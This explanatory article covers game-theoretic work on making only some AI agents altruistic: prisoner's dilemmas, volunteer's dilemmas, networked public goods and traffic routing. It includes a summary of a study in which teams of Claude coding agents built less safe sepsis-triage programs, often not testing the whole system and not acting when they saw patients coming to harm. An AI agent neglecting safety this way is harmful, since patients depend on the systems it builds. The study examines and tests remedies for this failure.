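# Limited altruism in multi-agent systems: whether making only some AI agents altruistic can benefit everyone

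## The question, and what it means for everyone to be better off

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers whose results depend on one another's choices, such as robots that share a warehouse floor or language-model assistants that negotiate for different people. Each agent normally pursues the objective its developer or owner gave it, without regard for how the others fare. Such agents can settle into a state that is worse for every agent than another state they could have reached together.

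One remedy is to change the agents' goals. The political scientist Robert Axelrod recommended this for human societies in 1984: "teach people to care about the welfare of others" (quoted in Apt and Schäfer, *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, 2011). With software, a designer can write the payoffs of others into an agent's objective, or train the agent until it behaves as if its objective included them. In limited altruism, the designer changes only some of the agents. That gives three cases to compare: no agents modified, some modified, and all modified. How they compare depends on the game and, more than one might expect, on who counts as "everyone".

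### Payoffs, equilibrium and the altruism weight

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a rule that assigns each player a payoff for every combination of strategies. The payoff may be money, time saved or anything else that can be expressed as a number. An agent's *material payoff* is what the agent, or the person it acts for, actually receives. A combination of strategies is an *equilibrium* (a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) if no player would do better, by its own objective, if it alone changed its strategy. In any other combination, at least one player has a reason to change, which is why game theorists predict equilibria.

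*Total welfare* is the sum of all material payoffs, and a *social optimum* is a combination of choices that makes this sum as large as possible. A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, gives at least one agent a higher material payoff and leaves nobody with a lower one. A change that raises one agent's payoff by ten units and lowers another's by one increases total welfare by nine, but it is not a Pareto improvement.

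An altruistic agent, or altruist, gives positive weight to the payoffs of others. If $p_i$ is the material payoff of agent $i$, the altruist maximises

$$u_i = p_i + w\sum_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where $w$ is its *altruism weight*. At $w = 0$ the agent is self-interested. At $w = 1$ it counts everyone equally, itself included, so it simply maximises total welfare. In between, an agent with $w = 1/2$ will give up one unit of its own whenever the others together gain more than two. An *unmodified* agent is one whose disposition the designer has not changed, and unless something else is known about it, it has $w = 0$.

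The altruist in this formula cares about what others receive, but not about the pleasure that other altruists take in its payoff. Including that pleasure would make the definition recursive, since each altruist's concern would depend on the others'. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, make the same choice and note that recursive versions reduce to the simple one under suitable technical conditions.

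Other researchers write the weight differently, and the numbers are not interchangeable. Apt and Schäfer give each player its own payoff plus $\alpha$ times total welfare. Since total welfare already includes the player's own payoff, this comes to $(1+\alpha)p_i$ plus $\alpha$ times the payoffs of the others. Dividing through by $1+\alpha$ changes no decision, and what remains is the formula above with

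$$w = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

So $\alpha = 1$ means $w = 1/2$, $\alpha = 2$ means $w = 2/3$, and full equality of concern appears only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Chen and colleagues also use the letter $\alpha$, for a blend of $1-\alpha$ parts own cost and $\alpha$ parts social cost. Multiplied out, their $\alpha$ is $w$ itself whenever social cost is the plain sum, and because they let every player have a different value, their model covers mixed populations. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, weigh an agent's own reward against the *average* reward of the others, on a scale that also runs below zero to cover spite. An altruism level of 1 in their model is only $w = 0.1$ in a group of eleven. (There are further models, including some for games in which agents form coalitions; Rothe (2021), in *Thou Shalt Love Thy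 Neighbor as Thyself When Thou Playest*, surveys them.)

### One prisoner's dilemma in three cases

In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

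| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 1−1 = 0 | 1, 1 |

The lower-left cell is simply 5, 0: a lone defector receives 5 and the agent it exploits receives nothing.

With no agent modified, each player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other defects. Both therefore defect, and total welfare is 2.

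If the row player is given $w = 1$ and the column player is left unmodified, the row player becomes an altruist that chooses the action with the higher total payoff. Cooperating yields a total of 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other player defects. The altruist therefore always cooperates, while the unmodified player still defects, so the altruist gets 0 and the unmodified player gets 5. Total welfare rises from 2 to 5, but the altruist's own payoff falls from 1 to 0.

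If both players have $w = 1$, both cooperate and receive 3 each.

| Agents modified | First agent | Second agent | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Modifying both agents is better than modifying one, and only modifying both is a Pareto improvement on the starting point. Going from one altruist to two is not a Pareto improvement either, because the second agent's payoff drops from 5 to 3. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, describes the same pattern with two farmers who choose between a toxic pesticide and a harmless method of pest control. When one farmer becomes altruistic, his income falls from 2 to 1 and his neighbour's rises from 2 to 4.

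The strength of the altruism matters as well as the number of altruists. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $0 + 5w$ to the altruist and defecting is worth $1 + w$, so the altruist cooperates if its weight is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3 + 3w$ and defecting is worth $5$, so the weight has to reach 2/3. Two agents with $w = 1/2$ would therefore each cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator. Without randomised choices, the only equilibria have one agent cooperating and the other defecting, for a total of 5. Giving both agents this weight therefore achieves no more than modifying one agent.

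### Four readings of "everyone"

*Total welfare* rose from 2 to 5 when the first agent became an altruist, although the first agent lost and only the second gained. The second agent could compensate the first by handing over 2 of its 5 units, which would leave both with more than the 1 they started with. Economists have long used this possibility of compensation to test reforms. But often the winner never pays, and in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) recalls the economist John Hicks's warning that progress without compensation had accumulated "a roll of victims".

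Someone who worries about bystanders may prefer to count the *unmodified agents only*. By that standard, making one player altruistic is a clear success, since the unmodified player's payoff rises from 1 to 5, and making every player altruistic looks worse for that player. But the measure can't be used once the designer has modified every agent, because there are no unmodified agents left to count.

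The strictest test is *every agent's material payoff*, which requires a Pareto improvement with the altruists included. Making a single agent altruistic does not meet this test in this game. The test also matches what people ordinarily mean by "benefit everyone".

The remaining reading counts *payoffs as the altruists themselves value them*. When the altruist changes its behaviour, its objective rises from $1 + 1 = 2$ to $0 + 5 = 5$. It has gained by its own measure, so on this reading everybody is better off. CORE Econ describes the altruistic farmer as "willingly" bearing the cost.

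Adding these valuations together counts the same benefit twice. The second agent's 5 units count both as its own payoff and as the altruist's satisfaction, giving a sum of 10 where only 5 units exist. Bergstrom shows how this can make a bad decision look worthwhile, using the example of two flatmates, Alice and Bob, who consider a larger apartment that costs an extra 250 dollars a month and would give Alice a study and Bob a lounge. Each values their own room at 100 dollars and the other's room at 50, so the benefits seem to total 300 dollars. But if they split the extra rent, each pays 125 dollars for something worth 100, and each also dislikes seeing the other pay too much. Both are worse off, by their altruistic standards as well as their selfish ones. The 300-dollar total includes the pleasure each takes in the other's room but leaves out their displeasure at the other's rent.

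When all agents share the same weight $w$, double counting does not change the ranking of outcomes, because the sum of valued payoffs is total welfare multiplied by the constant $1 + w(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of agents. In a mixed population, which is the case limited altruism concerns, the ranking can change. With one altruist at $w = 1$ and one unmodified agent, the unmodified agent's payoff counts twice and the altruist's only once. Mutual cooperation then scores $6 + 3 = 9$, while the outcome in which the altruist receives nothing scores $5 + 5 = 10$, so the sum ranks exploitation above cooperation.

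Bergstrom reports a dissenting view from the economist Michael Hanemann, who thought altruistic valuations as legitimate as valuations held for any other reason. Bergstrom's own results leave some room for this view, since people who care about each other can all prefer a change that leaves some of them privately worse off. The argument has force for a person who has come to care about a neighbour, but much less for a software agent whose altruism weight was set by a designer, because the agent's owner now receives 0 instead of 1 and need not share the agent's concern. A designer could even raise the total of valued payoffs without improving anything, since two agents that keep defecting have a total of 2 at $w = 0$ and 4 at $w = 1$. Outcomes should therefore be judged by material payoffs, even when altruism is used to predict what agents will do. Chen and colleagues measure performance by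 the original costs for much this reason, as do Rahn and Schäfer in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013).

### How much altruism cooperation requires

Apt and Schäfer turned the strength of altruism into a property of the game. Their *selfishness level* is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some social optimum becomes an equilibrium, when every player maximises its own payoff plus $\alpha$ times total welfare. (In a few contrived infinite games no smallest value exists, and the level is a limit.)

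For the prisoner's dilemma above, the social optimum is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6. A player who cooperates there scores $3 + 6\alpha$. By defecting it would score $5 + 5\alpha$, since its own payoff rises to 5 and the total falls to 5. Cooperation holds if

$$3 + 6\alpha \geq 5 + 5\alpha, \quad \text{that is, if } \alpha \geq 2$$

The selfishness level is 2, which corresponds to $w = 2/3$, the threshold found earlier. Apt and Schäfer calculate this level from the "appeal factor" of a deviation, which is the deviator's gain divided by the loss in total welfare. Here the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives a closed formula for two-player dilemmas, $(T-R)/(2R-T)$, where $T$ is the lone defector's payoff and $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation. With $T = 5$ and $R = 3$, the formula also gives 2.

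The definition assumes that *all* players have the same $\alpha$. Suppose instead that the designer modifies only the first player, with any weight. At mutual cooperation, the second player still receives 3 and could get 5 by defecting. Changing the first player's objective doesn't alter either payoff, so mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. In a single round of this game, one altruist can achieve at most the lopsided outcome, with a total of 5.

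A low selfishness level does not guarantee a good result either, because the definition requires only that *some* equilibrium be optimal. Roesch and colleagues find a level of zero for a stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is safer if it does not. Two self-interested players can still get stuck in mutual defection. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite level for their version of the tragedy of the commons, in which players overuse a shared resource. An infinite level translates to $w = 1$, which means that agents that favour themselves even slightly will not sustain the optimum.

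For mixed populations, it is more useful to count the altruists. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008), define the *optimal stability threshold* as the smallest number of altruists at which some equilibrium is optimal, and the *optimal anarchy threshold* as the smallest number at which every equilibrium is optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both thresholds are two when altruists have $w = 1$. Some games have no anarchy threshold, because a suboptimal equilibrium remains even when all agents are altruists. More altruists can also make things worse. According to *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024), this can happen in the large-population games it studies only if the welfare function is convex and the altruistic population is sufficiently large.

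Reaching the optimum is demanding, however, and a minority of altruistic agents can benefit everyone without reaching it. Two players are too few to show this. Apt and Schäfer also analyse a public goods game, in which each player may contribute to a common pot, a central authority multiplies the pot, and all players share the result equally. With ten agents, one unit each and a multiplier of 3, a contributed unit returns 0.3 to the contributor and 2.7 to the other nine together. So whatever the others do, a self-interested agent keeps its unit and an agent with $w$ above roughly 0.26 contributes it.

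| Altruists among ten | Each altruist | Each unmodified agent | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – | 30 |

If only three of the ten agents are altruists, they help the others but end up worse off themselves. With four altruists, every agent has more than the one unit it would have had in a group without altruists. Modifying a minority of the agents is then a Pareto improvement, although the altruists get less than the others. Modifying all ten would be better still for everyone.

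### Why a designer may reach only some agents

Changing every agent is better in both examples, but it is still worth studying what happens when only some change, partly because agents that share a system often have separate owners and nobody has the authority to retrain them all. Much of the experimental work assumes that one designer controls the whole population. Roesch and colleagues, for example, saw noticeably higher total welfare when they tested altruistic rewards in two simulated apple-gathering games, but they set $\alpha$ by hand to as much as 100 (a $w$ of about 0.99) and used one shared set of network parameters for all the agents.

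Training also takes computation, even in small simulations. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for how much of their rewards learning agents must share before they begin to cooperate. They trained for 18 million steps at each stage and repeated this with five random seeds. In one of their seven-agent games, average total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, each agent gave another's reward about 0.4 times the weight of its own. A designer who stopped slightly short of that level of sharing would have missed most of the gain despite doing most of the training.

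Owners could instead sign a contract to share rewards, which requires no altruism. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposes this because it may not be rational for independent, self-interested agents to adopt built-in concern for others. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a contract makes cooperation the better choice for both players as long as each keeps less than 60% of its own payoff, but it binds only those who sign. Without a contract, an owner who makes their agent altruistic sees their payoff fall from 1 to 0 if the other agent is unmodified, and from 5 to 3 if the other agent is already altruistic. The decision to modify one's own agent is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the original.

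## Tasks that need only a few contributors

In the prisoner's dilemma, a second cooperator adds to what the first one achieved, but in much shared work, contributions beyond those needed add nothing. For example, if five monitoring agents notice the same failed server, only one of them needs to restart it. Diekmann (1985) modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each player either volunteers, which lowers its own payoff, or holds back. If at least one player volunteers, everyone benefits, including those who held back, but if nobody does, everyone loses.

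Each player therefore prefers that someone else do the job, but would do it if sure that nobody else would. The best choice depends on what the others do, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player always does better by defecting. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* argues that many social dilemmas usually modelled as prisoner's dilemmas with many players are better described as volunteer's dilemmas.

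### Five agents and one job

Suppose there are five agents, the job is worth 10 to each of them, and volunteering lowers an agent's payoff by 4. Total welfare is highest when exactly one agent volunteers, at $50 - 4 = 46$. This is also an equilibrium for self-interested agents, because the volunteer gets 6 and would get 0 by not volunteering, while each of the others gets 10 and would get 6 by volunteering too. The game's selfishness level is therefore zero by Apt and Schäfer's measure.

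But there are five such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and agents that are copies of one another and cannot communicate have no way to pick one. So we assume for now that agents of the same type volunteer independently and with the same probability. We calculated the results below from these assumptions, and they do not come from a published study.

With no altruists, an agent that volunteers gets 6 for certain. An agent that holds back gets 10 unless the other four hold back too. If each agent holds back with probability $q$, the two choices are equally good when

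$$6 = 10(1 - q^4), \quad \text{so } q^4 = 0.4 \text{ and } q \approx 0.795$$

Each agent volunteers about 20% of the time and expects a payoff of 6, for a total of 30. In 32% of cases ($q^5$), nobody volunteers. Diekmann remarked that payoffs in this kind of equilibrium are low. Here, each agent does no better on average than if it volunteered every time.

Now give one agent an altruism weight of $w = 1$, so that it maximises total welfare. If nobody else volunteers, its volunteering creates 50 units of benefit at a cost of 4, and otherwise it just wastes 4. It therefore volunteers whenever the chance that all the others hold back is above $4/50 = 0.08$. If it volunteers for certain, the other four hold back, and total welfare is

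$$6 + 4 \times 10 = 46$$

No other equilibrium exists in which the four unmodified agents play alike. If the altruist always held back, for instance, the other four would face a volunteer's dilemma among themselves, with $q^3 = 0.4$. All four would then hold back at once 29% of the time, far above 8%, so the altruist would step in.

Making one agent altruistic is thus a Pareto improvement, because its own expected payoff stays at 6 while the other four agents' payoffs rise from 6 to 10. The agent doesn't need to be very altruistic. With weight $w$, it values the finished job at $10 + 40w$, and any $w$ above roughly 0.09 rules out the other equilibria.

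With five altruists, each is again indifferent when the chance that the other four all hold back is 0.08. If $s$ is the probability that an altruist holds back, then

$$50s^4 = 4, \quad \text{so } s^4 = 0.08 \text{ and } s \approx 0.532$$

The expected benefit is $50(1 - s^5) \approx 47.9$ and the expected cost is $4 \times 5 \times (1 - s) \approx 9.4$, which leaves a net benefit of 38.5. The same method gives the net benefit for the cases in between, where the unmodified agents do not contribute.

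| Altruists among five | Chance that each altruist volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Each altruist's payoff | Each unmodified agent's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32% | – | 6.0 | 30 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 6.0 | 10.0 | 46 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.6% | 6.3 | 9.9 | 42.3 |
| 3 | 72% | 2.3% | 6.9 | 9.8 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 57% | 3.4% | 7.4 | 9.7 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 47% | 4.3% | 7.7 | – | 38.5 |

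The total is 7.5 units lower with five altruists than with one. Duplicated effort accounts for 5.4 of those units, since an average of 2.3 altruists volunteer, more than the task needs. The other 2.1 units are lost when all five hold back, each expecting another to act. Stronger altruism would not help, because all five already want the highest total but don't know what the others are about to do.

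Whether one altruist is better than five depends partly on whose welfare counts. Total welfare is higher with one altruist, and the unmodified agents do better too. But the worst-off agent gets 6 with one altruist, while every agent gets 7.7 with five. Modifying all five is also a Pareto improvement on modifying none. If a designer picks the one altruist by lot, every owner gets an expected 9.2, though one will still end up with 6.

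### When the agents need not play alike

The drop from 46 to 38.5 depends heavily on the assumption that agents of the same type behave identically. Five altruists also have equilibria in which one volunteers and the rest don't, for a total of 46. If the designer numbers the agents and tells the first one to volunteer, no agent has a reason to disobey. The same instruction works for five self-interested agents, so altruism does not raise the total when a designer can assign the job.

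Agents with $w = 1$ all maximise the same quantity, so they are playing a common-payoff game. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about such games when all players follow the same strategy. If no small change to the shared strategy raises the common payoff, then no single player can raise it by deviating alone. The 38.5 outcome is an example, since the best probability for all five agents to share also satisfies $s^4 = 0.08$. Five identical altruists therefore do as well as identical agents can without communicating.

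Emmons and colleagues also found broad classes of games in which such randomised optima are unstable if several players deviate at once in different ways. The optimum is unstable here too, because if one altruist volunteers a little more often and another less often by the same amount, the expected total effort stays the same and the job goes undone less often. Altruists that learn separately can diverge in this way until one of them does the job, but altruists cannot diverge if they share a single set of parameters and have nothing to tell them apart.

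An agent can end up volunteering simply because it differs from the others. With four altruists and one unmodified agent, there is another equilibrium in which the *unmodified* agent always volunteers because it expects the altruists to hold back, and the total is again 46. With a lone altruist, however, the good outcome is the only one possible when the other agents all play the same way.

Developers could also build agents that always volunteer, even when another agent already has. With one such agent, the total payoff is 46, but each additional one lowers it by 4, so five give $50 - 20 = 30$, the same total as five self-interested agents. Extra volunteers can raise the total if they share the work. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) proposes a version in which the cost of volunteering falls exponentially as more players join. If each additional volunteer halved the individual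 cost in the example, five volunteers would each have a cost of 0.25 and the total would be 48.75, so modifying everyone would be better than modifying one agent.

### What people and language models do

In equilibrium, self-interested agents should each volunteer less often in a larger group, and the job should go undone more often even though more agents could do it. With the payoffs above, the chance that nobody volunteers is 16% for two agents and 32% for five, and it approaches 40% as the group grows. This fits the economist Mancur Olson's claim, quoted in *Let George Do It*, that larger groups fall further short of an optimal supply of collective goods.

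*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes experiments showing that people do volunteer less in larger groups, but it reports that researchers typically don't find the second effect. The total of 30 for unmodified agents may therefore be too pessimistic for human groups, and a designer who relied on it could overestimate the gain from adding an altruist.

Language models don't follow the equilibrium closely either. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds in several games, including a volunteer's dilemma. When the models could see the last forty rounds, they volunteered at the following average rates.

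| Training stage | Cost is 12.5% of the benefit | Cost is 87.5% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 81% | 70% |
| After training on demonstrations | 52% | 42% |
| After further training on preferences or rewards | 46% | 34% |

The models volunteered less as the cost rose, and training them to be better assistants also made them volunteer less. The groups did not necessarily earn less as a result. In the five-agent example, a shared volunteering rate of 80% would give a total of 34, compared with 38.5 at a rate of 47%. Liu and colleagues calculate earnings only for two other games, in which every contribution adds a fixed amount.

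Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no program could meet both. Sometimes a single agent did the work, and sometimes a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

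Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with a team than with a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 to 5 points for the remaining two. Team members were less likely to test the whole program and, when they saw patients coming to harm, less likely to try to fix the problem. In a regression across models, accounting for these behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4.

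The researchers then tried three ways of assigning responsibility. In the first, they told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the second, the manager gave that same responsibility to a single coder. In the third, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do about it. Neither telling everyone nor reporting to the manager reliably closed the gap. Making one coder responsible worked on three of the five models, and adding a written safety specification made it more reliable.

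This is close to the volunteer's dilemma, but the agents mostly failed by holding back, and there was little sign of the duplicated effort that five altruists would produce. The researchers changed who had the job without changing how much any agent cared about patients, which supports the earlier point that a clear role can substitute for altruism. The evidence is limited to Claude models, and these behaviours explained the gap less well in a second task, a news recommender.

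### Coordination problems that altruism creates

In the volunteer's dilemma, self-interested agents already have a coordination problem. The essay *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) shows that altruism can also create one where selfish agents would have none. In a two-agent example, each agent can start its work now or wait for the other. An agent that starts gets 3 whatever the other does. An agent that waits gets 2 if the other also waits and 0 if the other starts.

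Self-interested agents both start, for a total of 6, because starting always gives an agent a higher payoff. With one altruist, the unmodified agent still starts, so the altruist does too, and the total stays at 6. Making both agents altruists with $w = 1$ is risky in this game because it adds a second equilibrium, in which both wait, for a total of only 4. An altruist that expects its partner to wait will also wait, since starting would raise its own payoff by 1 but lower its partner's by 2. The same equilibrium exists for any weight of at least 1/2.

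The essay's second result is that agents that care about others, but care more about themselves, can produce lower total welfare than selfish agents, even without a coordination problem. Suppose agent A decides whether to share its database with agent B, and B decides whether to use only what it needs or as much as it wants.

| | B takes what it needs | B takes all it wants |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the database closed** | 10, 4 | 3, 2 |
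| **A shares it** | 9, 7 | 2, 11 |

If both agents are self-interested, A keeps the database closed and B takes only what it needs, for a total of 14. If both have $w = 1/2$, A shares, because B gains 3 and A loses only 1. But B then takes all it wants, because it gains 4 and counts A's loss of 7 as only 3.5. The total falls to 13. At $w = 1$, A shares, B takes only what it needs, and the total is 16. A designer therefore can't assume that making every agent partly altruistic will achieve part of the gain from full altruism.

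### Choosing which agent to modify

If one altruist is enough, the designer has to decide which agent it should be. When the agents differ, the obvious choice is the one that can do the job most cheaply. There is also a useful equivalence between altruism and low cost. In the five-agent game, an agent with weight $w$ makes the same choices as a self-interested agent whose cost is

$$\frac{4}{1 + 4w}$$

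At $w = 1$ this is 0.8 instead of 4. Research on volunteers with unequal costs is therefore indirect evidence about groups with one altruist.

In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) ran an experiment in which one person's sanction was enough to punish someone who broke a norm. In groups of equals, people volunteered less as the group grew. In unequal groups, members tacitly left the punishment to the person with the lowest cost of punishing.

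But in Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues' *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, the player who would give up the least by volunteering did not necessarily do so, even when the equilibrium in which that player volunteers was "risk dominant", roughly the safer one for players unsure what the others will do. *Evolutionary stability in the asymmetric volunteer's dilemma* (2014) even finds an equilibrium in which a "strong" player, one with an advantage as a volunteer, can defect more often than the weak ones.

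The same reversal can occur with slight altruism. If one of the five agents has $w = 0.05$, there is an equilibrium in which it volunteers 9% of the time and the others 24%. The altruist is willing to randomise only if the others volunteer fairly often, and they do so only if the altruist usually doesn't volunteer. Total welfare is 30.6, barely more than the 30 without an altruist. This equilibrium disappears above a weight of about 0.09, so a designer who relies on a single altruist should set its weight clearly above that.

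Participants in such experiments can often see who has the lowest cost, but unmodified agents may not know that one of the group is an altruist. Even if the four unmodified agents don't know this and keep volunteering 20% of the time, total welfare is still 42.7. The altruist gets 6 and the others get about 9.2 each on average.

### When contributions reach only some agents

In larger systems, a contribution may help only the agents nearby, and an agent may care about only some of the others. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Kempe and Vorobeychik, 2021) uses one network to represent who benefits from whose contributions and another to represent who cares about whom, and how much. The paper's motivating examples are mask-wearing and vaccination, where it is hard to change whom people meet but perhaps easier to change whom they care about.

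The designer starts with a target, which is a list of the agents that should contribute. It can strengthen or weaken links in the second network, at a price, and it looks for the cheapest set of changes that makes the target an equilibrium. An agent on the list contributes if

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\Delta_j \geq c_i - b_i$$

where $c_i$ is its cost, $b_i$ is what it gains from its own contribution, $\Delta_j$ is what neighbour $j$ gains, and $a_{ij}$ is how much agent $i$ cares about $j$. For an agent that should not contribute, the inequality runs the other way.

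Suppose an agent loses 6 by contributing, gains 2 itself, and gives each of three neighbours 3. Altruism has to make up the shortfall of 4, so the weights on the agent's links to those neighbours must add up to at least 4/3. The designer could set each to 4/9, or set one to 1 and another to 1/3. Concern for agents that the contribution doesn't reach does not help make up the shortfall.

The difficulty of finding the smallest changes needed depends on what the designer can control. Yu and colleagues show that some versions of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

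| What the designer can change | How hard the problem is |
|---|---|
| The strength of links, by any amount | Solvable efficiently with linear programming |
| One-way links, all or nothing | NP-complete in general, but efficient if either the benefits or the link prices are modest numbers |
| Mutual links, all or nothing, with everyone contributing | NP-complete in general, but efficient if every contribution is worth the same to each neighbour |
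| Mutual links, all or nothing, with only some contributing | NP-complete even to decide whether any set of links works |

With one-way links, the problem splits into a separate calculation for each agent. Each is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves picking items of different values and weights to reach a required value at the lowest total weight. Even in the general one-way case, a designer can get as close as they like to the optimal solution in reasonable time. A mutual link changes two agents at once, so a link meant to make one agent contribute may also lead another to contribute when it was supposed to hold back.

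Maiti and Dey (2022), in *On Binary Networked Public Goods Game with Altruism*, studied the related problem of deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises its choice. When each agent has only a limited number of neighbours, this problem can be solved efficiently for one-way altruism but remains hard for mutual altruism. They conclude that predicting how players will behave is much easier than making them behave in a desirable way.

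Software agents should usually fall into the easier categories, because a designer can set each agent's weights separately and by any amount. If the designer can only choose whether to modify an agent as a whole, the check is even simpler. Given the target, the designer modifies each contributor on the list that would not contribute out of self-interest.

The model leaves out two difficulties. The first is getting the agents to the target. Yu and colleagues assume that the designer can suggest an equilibrium and that agents will follow the suggestion unless they gain by deviating. In the five-agent volunteer's dilemma, a single volunteer is already an equilibrium, so their method would produce no changes. But one altruist was valuable there because nobody had told the agents who should volunteer, and the method doesn't address that problem.

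The other is choosing the target. Yu and colleagues leave open how to maximise total welfare on a limited budget, and note that many of their proofs would not carry over. If the five agents are in a line and each contribution reaches only the volunteer and its immediate neighbours, total welfare depends on who volunteers. If the second and fourth agents volunteer, they cover everyone, and total welfare is $50 - 8 = 42$. If the middle agent volunteers, its neighbours hold back, the two agents at the ends must contribute themselves, and the total is 38. With five agents, one can find the best arrangement by inspection, but finding the smallest group that covers a large network is NP-hard.

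## Shared roads and other congested resources

Each additional user of a road, server or radio channel slows down everyone already using it. By contrast, when five agents volunteer for a one-person job, the four extra volunteers waste only their own effort. Game theorists model shared resources like roads as *congestion games*. Each agent chooses one or more resources, and the delay on each resource depends on how many agents use it. An agent's material payoff is the negative of its total delay across the resources it chose, so total welfare is highest when the sum of all agents' delays is lowest.

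An *atomic* congestion game has a finite number of agents, each large enough to change the delays by its own choice, like a company that sends big batches of jobs to one of three servers. In a *nonatomic* game, traffic is a continuous flow in which a single car makes no measurable difference. This is the usual model of city traffic, and most of the examples below use it.

If a share $x$ of the traffic uses a road with delay $\ell(x)$, a self-interested driver looks only at $\ell(x)$. But an extra car also slows the others down. Its *marginal cost* counts both effects:

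$$\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x)$$

Here $\ell'(x)$ is the rate at which the delay rises with traffic, so the second term is the delay that the car imposes on everyone else. A driver with altruism weight $w$ multiplies the second term by $w$. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) proves that if automated cars each try to minimise total delay, they end up on the routes with the lowest marginal cost. A toll equal to the second term would have the same effect on self-interested drivers, so research on road pricing also applies to altruists.

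### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920. Traffic from one town to another can use a wide road, which always takes one hour, or a narrow road, which takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic uses it.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so self-interested drivers all take it, and everyone needs an hour. If half of them took the wide road, the average would be $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$ hours, which is the lowest possible. For road traffic, the *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time. Here it is $1/0.75 = 4/3$.

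Now let a share $a$ of the drivers be altruists with $w = 1$. The marginal cost of the narrow road is $2x$, so altruists avoid it as long as more than half the traffic is on it. If $a$ is at most one half, all the altruists take the wide road, and the unmodified drivers have the narrow road to themselves, with a delay of $1-a$. The average delay is

$$a \times 1 + (1-a)(1-a) = 1 - a + a^2$$

| Share of altruists | Average delay of altruists | Delay of unmodified drivers | Average delay |
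|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |

Modifying half the drivers achieves the full benefit. Adding more altruists doesn't reduce total travel time any further, because they take places on the narrow road that unmodified drivers would otherwise take. Every later row is a Pareto improvement on the first, since the altruists still need at most an hour and everyone else arrives sooner.

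The first few altruists make the most difference. If 10% of drivers are altruists, they achieve 36% of the possible saving, and they need not be very altruistic. With 90% of the traffic on the narrow road, a driver prefers the wide one if $(1+w) \times 0.9$ exceeds 1, so a weight above roughly 0.11 is enough. Giving that weight to all drivers would achieve no more than giving it to a tenth of them, because once a tenth have left the narrow road, the others have no reason to follow. The average falls to 0.75 only if a larger share of drivers are strongly altruistic.

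Altruists help even more when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If the narrow road takes $x^{20}$ hours, it is fast until it is almost full. Self-interested drivers again all take it and need an hour, but if 14% of the traffic takes the wide road, the average falls to about 0.18 hours. The price of anarchy grows without limit as the exponent rises. Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* starts from this problem, which can arise with only two parallel links.

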